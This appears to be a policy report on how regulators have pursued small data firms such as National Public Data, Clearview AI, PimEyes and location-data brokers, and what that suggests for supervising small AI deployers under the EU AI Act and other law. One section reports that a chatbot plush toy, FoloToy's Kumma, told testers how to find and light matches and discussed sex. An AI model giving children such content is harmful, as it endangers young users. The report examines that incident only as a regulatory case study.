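# Enforcement against small data firms and its lessons for governing small AI deployers

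## What a regulator can do to a small data firm or a small AI firm

Since 2018, privacy and consumer regulators have acted against several small companies that made money from other people's personal data. Some copied photographs of faces from the web, some profiled voters for political campaigns, and some sold files on people who had never heard of them. These cases are relevant to anyone who now has to supervise small companies that sell AI products without having made the AI. Both kinds of company can affect millions of people with only a handful of staff, but the usual enforcement tools depend on a firm having money, premises and a reputation to protect.

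National Public Data, a background-check business in Florida, had few assets. A hacker broke into its systems in December 2023, and the stolen data went on sale the following April. The leaked files covered more than 272 million people, many of them dead, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), but the firm told regulators in Maine that the number was 1.3 million. Its parent company, Jerico Pictures, filed for bankruptcy in October 2024. The Record's *National Public Data files for bankruptcy, citing fallout from cyberattack* reports from the court papers that the company had no dedicated offices, and that its president ran it from his home and kept much of its infrastructure in independent data centres. The company declared $39,225 in the bank and about $5,400 of equipment. Its revenue had peaked at $1.15 million in 2023. Its insurer had declined to pay, and most of the listed creditors were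 state attorneys general.

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the penalty or damages that the law imposes. The threat of reputational harm also gave regulators little leverage. The firm said its paying customers left after the breach, but the people in its files had never been customers, so they had no business to take elsewhere.

### The firms

A facial-recognition scraping firm automatically copies photographs from public web pages, converts each face into a numerical template, and sells a search service. A client uploads a picture and gets back matching pictures with links to where they appeared. The best-known such firm is Clearview AI, which has a database of more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

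A political microtargeting firm combines voter records with consumer and social media data, predicts which messages will persuade each voter, and sells the predictions or the advertising to campaigns. Cambridge Analytica, which used data from Facebook profiles, made the practice widely known. Demand peaks around elections, so the practice may be over before an investigation is under way.

A data broker sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, and California's legal test is worded almost the same way. National Public Data was a data broker. Some brokers buy data from public registers and from each other. Others get data on people's movements through a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that developers build into their apps. An SDK can report a phone's location to the company that wrote it.

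A small AI deployer is a small firm selling a product that runs on an AI model someone else made, usually a foundation model, which is a general model that many firms can rent or download and build into products. One example is FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore that sells Kumma, a $99 plush bear with a chatbot inside. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported that the bear had explained to testers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. The bear's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI told Veltman (2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*) that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies.

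Soon after the suspension, FoloToy's website listed the bear with a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance, as eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported. Before the end of the month, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales after a week's safety review. Customers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 for the bear, though neither company confirmed to Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, that OpenAI had formally lifted the suspension. No regulator had ordered the pause in sales, which FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* described as "not a regulatory requirement" but "a choice."

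### Who answers for the product under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role. Under *Article 3*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. A newspaper that drafts articles with a chatbot it has bought is therefore a deployer. A company like FoloToy that sells to the public, which this report calls a small AI deployer, is usually a provider under the Act.

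The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A toymaker that rents a language model and adds a voice, a character, some filters and a plush body has therefore made a system, which it sells under its own brand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe nearly the same case: a company that offers a chatbot or image generator under its own name in the EU is a provider, wherever it is based. The Act also has a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a provider that integrates a model into its system, including a model supplied by another company under contract.

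A firm that only puts its own name on another company's AI system counts as a provider under Article 25 if the system is high-risk (the Act's category for uses such as border control), as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. For a lower-risk product, whether the firm is a provider depends on the Act's general definition. The Commission's guidelines give an example of a company taking over another's system, but that company also modifies it, for instance with new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the definition should be read. A shop that resells a chatbot under the maker's brand is a distributor, not a provider.

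A small firm does not become answerable for the underlying model just by providing a product built on it. A company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Few small firms will come near that with a large model.

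A firm's role also determines who supervises it. National market surveillance authorities enforce the transparency rules against most firms. The Commission's AI Office enforces them only where one company supplies both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A national authority therefore supervises the maker of a talking toy bear that runs on a rented model. Since 2 August 2026 the maker has had to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. Fines for breaking the transparency rules run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with some allowance for small companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers undressing apps, however well they are labelled.

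### The levers

A lever is any means of changing a firm's conduct. An official dealing with a small firm has roughly seven, leaving aside rules written specially for AI:

- Data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, requires a firm to have a lawful ground for using personal data and lets national authorities order it to stop.
- Consumer protection law does much of the same work where no general privacy statute exists. In the United States the main provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.
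- Private lawsuits let the people affected bring the case themselves. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) allows this for the misuse of face and fingerprint data.
- Fines take money from the firm, if it has any.
- Orders tell a firm what to do or stop doing. A consent order is a binding settlement, usually without an admission of a breach; a deletion order makes the firm destroy unlawfully obtained data and sometimes the models it trained on them.
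- Intermediaries are the companies a small firm needs in order to operate, such as app stores, hosts, payment processors and model suppliers. They can refuse service with or without a regulator's prompting. In December 2026 Amazon began pulling many AI toys from its store and tightening its checks on new ones, according to Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*.
- Registration obliges a firm to declare itself to an authority before anyone has complained about it.

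Failure to register is easy to prove, although a registration requirement looks like the weakest of these tools. California requires data brokers to register each January. National Public Data should have registered by 31 January 2024 but did so on 18 September, 230 days late. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Default Decision and Order* (2025) imposed a fine of $200 a day, or $46,000 in total. The agency did not have to show how the firm had obtained its data or whether it had protected them properly. It mailed the accusation to two Florida addresses on 19 February 2025, the firm did not file a defence within the fifteen days allowed, and the agency's board decided the case without a hearing on 2 May, about ten weeks later.

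The late paperwork was easy to prove, but the fine for it was still hard to collect. The fine was slightly larger than the firm's declared bank balance and equipment combined, and dozens of state attorneys general were already among the creditors.

### What counts as success

Regulators tend to announce the size of a fine, which shows what a firm owes but little about what happened afterwards. It is more informative to check separately whether the conduct stopped, whether the firm deleted the data, whether anyone collected the money, and whether other firms were deterred. The National Public Data case does poorly on most of these tests.

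Jerico Pictures' National Public Data website closed in December 2024 amid the lawsuits. Malwarebytes' *National Public Data returns after massive Social Security Number leak* (2025) reported that by August 2025 a people-search service was running under the same name and at the same web address, with a new owner that denied any connection with Jerico. For an official who wants to protect the people in the files, tracking the sale of searches seems better than tracking the company, since a company can disappear while its brand and domain remain in use.

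California's order required only payment, not deletion. Deleting Jerico's own copy of the data would have had limited value by then. The company told the bankruptcy court that the leaked data was "relatively ubiquitous within the hacking community", and no order to Jerico could have removed those copies.

The California regulator had filed a claim in the bankruptcy as early as October 2024, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Brings Enforcement Action Against Florida Data Broker* (2025). It was competing for money with private claimants, who had brought more than a dozen lawsuits by the time of the bankruptcy filing. The company had "no significant concrete business assets", according to MLex.

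Deterrence is the hardest of the four to establish. National Public Data was the sixth broker that the agency pursued in its sweep of unregistered firms, and the first five all settled. Those settlements are mildly encouraging, but they show only how firms behave once a regulator has named them. A rise in the number of brokers that register on time without being prompted would be better evidence of deterrence.

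Speed needs its own measure because a remedy that arrives after the harm is done may pass every other test and still be of little use. Time to effect is the time from public exposure of a practice to a documented change in the firm's conduct. Also recording the date of the first binding act (an order, fine or judgment that the firm must legally obey) helps show whether the law contributed to the change.

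In the California registration case, National Public Data acknowledged the breach on 12 August 2024, registered as a broker five weeks later, and was fined the following May. The fine cannot have caused the registration, which came more than seven months earlier, although the prospect of a fine may have. Publicity, the lawsuits and the other investigations are also plausible causes, and the dates alone don't show which of these led the firm to register.

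No regulator has issued an order over Kumma to date. Exposure and change came within a few weeks of each other in late 2025, with a consumer group's report and a supplier's decision in between. Even here, the date of the change is open to argument. FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products, but eNCA reported that a check of the company's website that week found the bear still available at the usual price. PIRG later acknowledged that the company had altered the toy, according to Combs (2025), and FoloToy quotes PIRG as finding the bear "better behaved" in a re-test. An outsider's re-test is much stronger evidence of change than a firm's announcement, so where there is one, its date is the one to use.

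### What data firms and AI deployers share, and where they part

Small data firms and small AI firms have little money to pay fines and perhaps nobody whose job is to answer a regulator's letters. Their size can also help, because one person may be able to change the product in an afternoon. FoloToy's overhaul took only a week. Both kinds of firm are also mobile. FoloToy sells to American families from Singapore, and National Public Data's domain name outlasted its first owner. Both also depend on suppliers. National Public Data kept its records in other companies' data centres, and FoloToy's bear cannot talk without another company's model.

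A small data firm and a small AI deployer own different things. A data firm's value lies in its database, which it normally holds itself, so a deletion order leaves it with nothing to sell. An AI deployer often owns almost nothing comparable. It has a brand, a set of written instructions to the model, and perhaps some filters and a customer list. If a regulator had all of that destroyed, the firm could probably rebuild most of it within days.

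An AI deployer needs a model, so a supplier's refusal ought to hurt it more than most orders would. How much depends on how quickly it can find another supplier. FoloToy states that its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default, and the bear's move to Coze suggests that switching is not hard. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model no longer depends on a model supplier, because anyone can copy and run the model's trained parameters without the maker's further involvement.

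The two kinds of firm overlap, since some AI products collect personal data as they run. Teresa Murray, who directs PIRG's consumer watchdog programme, told Veltman that AI toys may be collecting children's voices, names, dates of birth and favourite friends. A toymaker that keeps such recordings is both a small data firm and an AI deployer, so a regulator can use data protection law and deletion orders against it as it would against a data broker.

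## Reaching a firm that has no presence in the country

Clearview AI, the face-search company, is the fullest test so far of whether privacy regulators can act against a firm based abroad. It is a Delaware company with a legal address in New York and no office in Europe. Since 2021, authorities in nine countries have told it to stop collecting photographs of people, to delete some or all of those it holds, or both. Clearview has fought some of these decisions in court and ignored others.

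### How the face search works

The best public account of the product is in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British ruling that draws on evidence from the company's general counsel. Along with each photograph, Clearview's programs copy the page's address, any text beside the picture and, on social media, the name and description on the profile. The software discards pictures without a face and turns each remaining face into a template called a vector, a long list of numbers. Similar faces get similar vectors, which Clearview stores close together so that searches run quickly. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

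Clients are usually police forces or security agencies. When a client runs a search, the system compares the new face's vector with the stored ones and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The client has to decide whether the pictures show the same person. The web page linked to each result may reveal the person's name, job or friends.

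Every search runs against the whole database, so when a police officer in Panama looks for a local suspect, the system also processes the faces of people in Leeds and Lyon. The legal dispute is about whether this gives British and European regulators any authority over the company.

### When the GDPR reaches a foreign firm

The GDPR covers a firm with no establishment in the EU if the firm uses personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU (Article 3(2)(a)) or monitoring their behaviour there (Article 3(2)(b)). Clearview says it has no European customers, so regulators have mainly relied on the monitoring provision. The UK GDPR contains the same rule for people in the UK.

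The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the UK regulator's decisions, broke Article 3(2)(b) into four elements, all of which have to be present:

1. The firm processes personal data. Copying, storing and comparing photographs all count, and Clearview did not dispute this.
2. The data are about people in the territory. Nobody produced a list of British faces, but the tribunal inferred that a database of billions of pictures from the open web must contain some.
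3. The firm has no establishment in the territory. Both sides agreed on this.
4. The processing is related to monitoring those people's behaviour, and the behaviour takes place in the territory.

Nearly all the argument has been about the fourth element. The First-tier Tribunal's working test for "behaviour" was whether describing it requires a verb, so smoking or driving a car counts but a person's height or age doesn't. The regulator's barrister questioned Clearview's witness about the company's file on one man, which had pictures of him drinking, performing music, holding a large number of dollar bills and carrying a handgun, as well as more than one police mugshot.

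The two tribunals disagreed about whether Clearview's own work counted as "monitoring". The First-tier Tribunal thought that sorting faces by their vectors was a mathematical exercise that revealed nothing about what anyone did, so only Clearview's clients were monitoring people. The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview monitors people too, because it collects pictures that reveal a lot about people's behaviour and sorts them by person so that someone can profile those people later. It accepted a comparison with a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby, which monitors the guests even if nobody watches the footage.

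The judges also read "related to" broadly. Even if only the clients monitor people, they could not do it in this way without Clearview's database, and the judges thought that connection was close enough. Clearview therefore falls within Article 3(2)(b) whether or not it does the monitoring itself.

This definition of monitoring is wide, and its limits are unclear. Ordinary search engines and web archives also collect and sort material about people automatically. Clearview differs from them mostly in its purpose. It marketed its service as a tool for investigating individuals as well as identifying them.

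### Why each country acts alone

A company with its main office in the EU deals mostly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is, which leads on cross-border cases for the others. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority can investigate and fine it separately. The GDPR requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did. A representative would have given regulators an address to write to, but Clearview would still have had no lead authority.

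This arrangement helps regulators because no single slow authority can hold up the rest. Privacy groups used it in May 2021 to file coordinated complaints against Clearview in several countries, as reported in Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021). The disadvantage is that each authority had to repeat much the same investigation and then try to deliver and collect its own fine.

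| Authority | Date | What it required | Fine | Paid | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Delete one complainant's face template | None | Not applicable | Clearview claimed to have deleted some data |
| Canada (federal and three provinces) | Findings February 2021; provincial orders December 2021 | Stop collecting, delete | None | Not applicable | No confirmation |
| Australia | October 2021 | Stop collecting, delete | None | Not applicable | No confirmation |
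| Italy | February 2022 | Stop, delete | €20 million | Nothing by April 2025 | Apparently nothing |
| UK | May 2022 | Stop, delete | £7,552,800 | Nothing due during the appeal | No confirmation |
| Greece | July 2022 | Stop, delete | €20 million | Nothing by April 2025 | Apparently nothing |
| France | Order November 2021; fine October 2022 | Stop, delete | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 for ignoring the order | Nothing by April 2025 | Apparently nothing |
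| Austria | May 2023 | Delete the complainant's data | None | Not applicable | No confirmation |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | Stop, delete | €30.5 million | Nothing by April 2025 | Apparently nothing |

The EU fines total €95.7 million. Clearview had not paid any of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian reporters. Clearview also ignored the French supplement, which is a useful test of escalation because it punished the company specifically for disobeying the earlier order.

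Australia's regulator had more legal success against Clearview but no greater practical effect. A tribunal confirmed in May 2023 that Australian privacy law applied to the company, which dropped its appeal that August. A year later the regulator announced that it would take no further action, although nobody had publicly confirmed that Clearview had deleted Australians' pictures.

### The UK case

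Clearview has contested jurisdiction at greatest length in the UK. On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now the Information Commission, issued the fine and, in an enforcement notice, ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed on 29 June. Even an appeal that eventually fails delays enforcement, because under UK law the regulator can't collect a penalty while an appeal is pending, and a firm generally doesn't have to obey an enforcement notice in the meantime.

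The First-tier Tribunal heard the question of jurisdiction first, in November 2022, but did not decide it until 17 October 2023, and apologised for the delay. It accepted the ICO's argument on monitoring but ruled against it overall. The GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal reasoned that this exclusion covered Clearview's processing because its clients were foreign police and security bodies. Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers pointed out at the time that Clearview is not itself a foreign government, as their *A clearer view of material scope* (2025) recalls.

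The Upper Tribunal took the same view on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion divides powers between the EU and its member states and does not apply to private companies that sell to foreign governments. A company can share a state's immunity if it acts as the state's servant or agent, but Clearview's barrister did not claim that Clearview had done so. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the regulator won on three of its four grounds.

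The ground the ICO lost on appeal shows other officials the risk of leaving out evidence at the first hearing. Between June 2019 and March 2020, a small number of British clients tried Clearview's service and ran 721 searches. This trial was probably the ICO's simplest link between Clearview and the UK, since it involved customers in the country. The ICO relied on the trial in its fine notice, but its lawyers left it out of their written and oral submissions to the First-tier Tribunal. The Upper Tribunal refused to fault the lower tribunal for overlooking it.

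Clearview got permission to appeal again on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case, which concerns the reach of both the EU and UK GDPR, from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The court appears not to have given judgment by early December 2026.

*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three questions before the court, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. They are whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states takes it outside the law. Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. If the judges find the Upper Tribunal's definition of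 monitoring too wide, they could still rely on the clients' monitoring, but they would then have to decide whether the clients' status as foreign states protects Clearview.

If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right, two questions that more than four years of litigation have not yet settled.

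### Clearview's side

Clearview maintains that it is an American company doing lawful business elsewhere. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said it had no place of business and no customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR.

Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, gave the Upper Tribunal a fuller version. She began with comity, the principle that states respect each other's authority. She argued that a British regulator who makes Clearview change its database also changes a tool that foreign police use, and so indirectly interferes with their work. She also argued that it is futile to legislate for people outside the country's reach, that a foreign firm can't know what its clients do with search results, and that such a heavy law is disproportionate to a slight connection with the UK. *Clearview AI spars with UK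 ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that a deletion order could put it out of business.

The comity argument deserves some weight. If Clearview deleted every British face, an American detective would get different search results, and American voters have had no say in British privacy law. But Proops accepted that foreign states could do their work without Clearview, and conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the case depended on the ordinary meaning of the words. The argument about clients is weaker, because Clearview sold its product for investigations and knew in general terms what clients used it for.

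The unpaid fines suggest that Clearview is right about futility in practice. The argument still failed in the Upper Tribunal, because Article 3(2) expressly applies to firms abroad and the judges saw no reason to read it as narrowly as the words allow. Clearview's proportionality argument may do better later, since the judges said proportionality would be relevant when a tribunal considers the notices themselves.

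### Why the fines go uncollected

Some authorities could not deliver their decisions to Clearview. Greece's data protection authority sent its penalty through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York. A consular document from September 2024, obtained by Solomon, records that "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried its New York consulate and got no reply. In France, Clearview did not answer the 2021 order and skipped its sanction hearing the following year.

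Delivery would not have solved the larger problem of collecting the fines. Clearview has no known assets in the EU for an authority to seize, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect a European regulator's fine. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, had already warned that such fines might be unenforceable abroad. Countries generally treat them as matters of public law and don't enforce each other's public-law decisions unless a treaty provides for it. Greece's tax authority would normally collect the €20 million fine, but the Greek data protection authority said it couldn't start the process because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. The UK regulator would probably face the same difficulty if it won its case.

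The same law works much better against Google, Amazon and Meta because they have European offices. A small firm can avoid that exposure to enforcement by never opening an office there.

The Greek authority knew this when it chose its penalty. It considered a reprimand but imposed the maximum fine, which one official described to Solomon as a strategy of "name and shame". That is a defensible reason for a fine, but it depends on the firm caring about its reputation in Greece. Clearview's customers are police forces on other continents, and there is little sign that the fine deterred them.

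### What regulators tried next

Regulators can seek help in the United States. France's authority has reportedly approached the Federal Trade Commission, and Italy's state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Neither step is known to have led to a payment or deletion. Solomon's reporters expected even more resistance under a US administration that treats foreign sanctions on American technology companies as unfair. People in the United States can sue Clearview at home, although an appeals court has thrown out the main class settlement, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

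Authorities could also pursue the people who run the company. The Dutch authority told Solomon that it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, but it has published few details. In Austria, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint on 28 October 2025. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austria's could send executives to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

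PPC Land's headline, *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, overstates this step. Noyb asked prosecutors to act, and only they can bring charges. Charges might make executives reconsider travelling to Europe, which is more than any of the fines has achieved, but they would not delete any of Clearview's photographs.

Regulators have had the most direct success acting against a firm's local customers, whom they can locate and fine. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in February 2021 after officers used Clearview. The Dutch authority has since warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk heavy penalties if they use it. Targeting customers seems to be the best available way to stop local use, but it has no effect on an American or Brazilian police force searching European faces.

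### Did the orders keep Clearview out of Europe?

A defender of the European regulators could say that the orders served their main purpose by closing a market of several hundred million people to Clearview, even though the company paid nothing. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that people there could apparently reach the tool only by using a virtual private network to disguise their location.

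The dates don't support the strongest version of this claim. The New York Times exposed Clearview's practices in January 2020, and the company's British trial ended that March, more than two years before the UK notices and before any European authority ruled against it. Clearview also left Canada in July 2020, while the privacy commissioners there were still investigating. By this report's measure, time to effect in the UK was about two months. No fine or order can have caused the change, but bad publicity and the prospect of enforcement may well have.

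The orders have probably made it harder for Clearview to return to Europe. If it opened an office or signed a large contract there, several authorities would have something to seize, and the unpaid EU fines alone come to almost €96 million. European police forces also now know that regulators consider the service illegal. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody knows whether Clearview would otherwise have returned.

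But the regulators also ordered Clearview to delete data, and keeping its sales staff out of Europe does nothing for the people in its database. The company's former chief executive said it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show where someone lives, although after a settlement in Illinois it did block pictures tagged as coming from that state. As far as outsiders can tell, Clearview still holds European faces and lets clients elsewhere search them. The orders may have helped to prevent the use of its service in Europe, but they have not stopped the company from using Europeans' data.

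### PimEyes and the firm that moves

PimEyes, which sells face searches to the public for a small fee, is an example of a firm that started within a regulator's reach and then left. Two Polish developers launched it in 2017, its registration later moved to the Seychelles, and a Georgian academic bought it in 2021. Solomon reports that it is now believed to be registered in Belize.

If PimEyes had stayed in Poland, the Polish authority could have led a case for the whole EU, inspected the premises and collected a fine through the Polish courts. It lost those options when PimEyes moved, while the website carried on much as before. In December 2022, the authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, but PimEyes had already left the EU.

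PimEyes told the reporters that it does not process biometric data and only uses "photo indexing" to find websites with similar pictures. The GDPR covers ordinary photographs of identifiable people as well as biometric data, so this claim would not exempt the company even if it were true. The legal case for jurisdiction may be simpler than the one against Clearview, because if PimEyes sells to people in the EU, Article 3(2)(a) applies and a regulator need not prove monitoring.

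Collecting a fine would probably be at least as hard, since a regulator would first have to find out who owns the company and where it keeps its money. Solomon's partner IrpiMedia also found smaller face-search sites that operate anonymously, use offshore hosts and charge in cryptocurrency, so a regulator may have no one to serve a fine on.

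## Using consumer protection law where there is no general privacy law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wants to stop a company selling records of people's movements, it usually relies on the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. It used Section 5 to reach settlements with five location-data businesses between January 2024 and May 2026. The FTC's difficulty was applying a law that does not mention privacy. Unlike the European regulators that pursued Clearview, it had no trouble reaching the companies, because all five were American.

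The data comes from phone apps, which record the phone's coordinates and the time and attach a mobile advertising ID. The operating system assigns this code, and it stays the same unless the owner resets it. A list of the places recorded under one ID will usually show where the phone's owner sleeps, even though the ID does not include a name.

### What counts as deceptive or unfair

A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. X-Mode Social, a data broker in Virginia, published two apps, Drunk Mode and Walk Against Humanity, without telling users that their locations would go to government contractors for national security purposes. The FTC's *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024) treats this as a deceptive omission because users had no way of finding out. The FTC also charged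 X-Mode with supplying the means of deception because it had written misleading sample privacy notices for other app developers.

Many brokers never communicate with the people in their files, which makes deception hard to allege. The FTC can then argue unfairness, for which Congress wrote a three-part test in 1994. A practice is unfair only if:

1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
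2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC can usually show that people could not have avoided the injury, because they had never heard of the company. Which benefits a judge must weigh depends partly on what the FTC asks for. In the Kochava case it asked only for the removal of data about sensitive places, so the judge did not have to weigh the benefits of all location data. Whether the injury is substantial has been the most disputed question, because selling a record of someone's visit to a clinic seldom costs that person money.

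### Why a first breach brings an order and no fine

Section 5 gives the FTC no general power to fine a company for a first breach. In its administrative procedure, the agency issues a complaint and then an order, and it can seek a penalty only if the company later breaks the order. The FTC gave the maximum penalty as $50,120 per violation when it announced the X-Mode settlement. Some specific rules and statutes allow a fine for a first breach, but the FTC did not use them in these five cases.

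The FTC can also sue in federal court under Section 13(b) of the same Act. For decades, courts let it use Section 13(b) to recover money for consumers as well as to stop the conduct. The Supreme Court ended this in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, by holding unanimously that the section allows injunctions but not refunds. Another section of the Act still allows refunds, but the FTC generally has to win an administrative order first and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show for a practice whose legality was still in dispute.

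The FTC sued Kochava under Section 13(b) sixteen months after the AMG ruling ended monetary relief under that section, so it could win only an injunction. This limit matters less when a firm has no money to collect, but it still weakens deterrence because a broker can keep what it earned from selling data before the FTC caught it.

### The four firms that settled at once

X-Mode collected billions of location signals a day from its own apps, other developers' apps that contained its SDK, and other brokers. It sold the data to hundreds of clients, and until May 2023 it had no policy of removing sensitive places from the raw data. It also compiled custom lists. For a clinical research company, it identified people in Ohio who had been within 200 metres of places such as cardiologists' offices and pharmacies. Between June 2018 and July 2020, it ignored some Android users' opt-outs from personalised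 advertising.

The FTC's complaint had seven counts, five of unfairness and two of deception. It covered both X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, which took over most of X-Mode's operations in 2021. The agency announced the complaint and the settlement together on 9 January 2024 and issued the final *Decision and Order* on 11 April. The order bans the sale and use of sensitive location data and requires the firm to check that people have consented to the collection of other location data.

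On 18 January 2024, the FTC announced a case against InMarket Media, a Texas marketing company whose SDK was in more than 300 outside apps and two of its own. InMarket's own apps told users that they would use their location to award shopping points or trigger reminders. According to the FTC, InMarket also used their location to sort people into nearly 2,000 advertising audiences, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy".

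The FTC's *InMarket Media LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out three counts of unfairness and one of deception. One unfairness count concerned only how long InMarket kept the data, which was up to five years. The FTC argued that keeping it longer than necessary was itself likely to injure people, because it raised the risk of a leak or misuse. The order bars InMarket from selling any precise location data, whether or not the place is sensitive. The FTC (2024) announced on 1 May that the order was final, about three and a half months after the complaint.

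X-Mode and InMarket both relied on contracts that told app developers to get their users' consent. The FTC argued that a contract is not enough unless the company checks that the developer complies with it. This makes a broker responsible for how its suppliers obtained the data, even when the broker never deals with the people the data describes.

The FTC brought the next two cases at the same time, in December 2024. It alleged that Gravy Analytics drew virtual boundaries around places and events and listed the phones inside them. The company compiled lists of people at "breast cancer-related events" and of churchgoers in Minnesota, and sold categories such as "likely Republican voter". Mobilewalla allegedly sold records of visits to sensitive places, tied to advertising IDs, along with audiences based on people's characteristics. It had collected much of its data from the automated auctions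 where advertisers bid to show ads on phones.

The FTC argued in both cases that the firms' practices were unfair, mainly because the firms lacked people's informed consent. Both orders ban the sale and use of sensitive location data, and the Mobilewalla order also bars the company from collecting data from advertising auctions. The orders became final in January 2025, less than two months after the complaints and shortly before the change of administration.

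The settled cases look faster than they were, because the FTC published each complaint only once the firm had agreed to terms. The first two digits of an FTC file number normally give the financial year in which the agency opened the matter. Based on those digits, the FTC probably opened the InMarket case by September 2020 and the X-Mode and Gravy cases by September 2021. If so, each case took at least two and a half years to reach a final order.

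### Why Kochava took almost four years

Kochava, a data analytics company in Idaho, sued the FTC first, so the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the FTC's suit of August 2022 as a countersuit. Kochava's data covered about 35 million phones a day, with a location for each roughly every fifteen minutes. Using a free sample, the FTC found a phone that had been at a women's reproductive health clinic and worked out where it was kept overnight.

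Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the complaint in May 2023, although his *Memorandum Decision and Order* accepted much of the FTC's legal argument. Kochava had argued that a practice cannot be unfair unless it also breaks some other law or settled policy, as a federal appeals court in another part of the country had held. Winmill found no such requirement in the Act. He also held that a loss of privacy can be a substantial injury even without financial or physical harm.

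The FTC lost because of the facts it had pleaded. It alleged only that buyers "could" or "may" use the data to identify people and then harass or discriminate against them, but the statute requires injury to be at least likely.

Winmill also thought the alleged loss of privacy was not severe enough, for three reasons. First, a buyer would have to infer the private fact, and a phone at a cancer clinic might belong to a patient, a relative or a pharmacist. Second, anyone could lawfully watch a person walk into the building. Third, the FTC had not indicated how many people were affected. The second reason seems weak, since no bystander can follow 35 million phones at once, and Winmill gave it much less weight the following year.

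In June 2023, the FTC filed a new complaint that added real cases in which people were harmed after someone disclosed similar data about them. It also described more of Kochava's products, including profiles of more than 300 million people, with up to 300 pieces of information on each, and records of how people used over 275,000 apps. Kochava objected that none of the harm involved its own data, and denied that customers could link its products.

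Winmill let the case proceed in his second *Memorandum Decision and Order* (February 2024). He held that harm from similar data was enough to support the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause injury. Unreliable inferences were also less of a problem than before, because the FTC now alleged that Kochava drew inferences itself and had better evidence for them. For example, daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment is strong evidence that the user has cancer.

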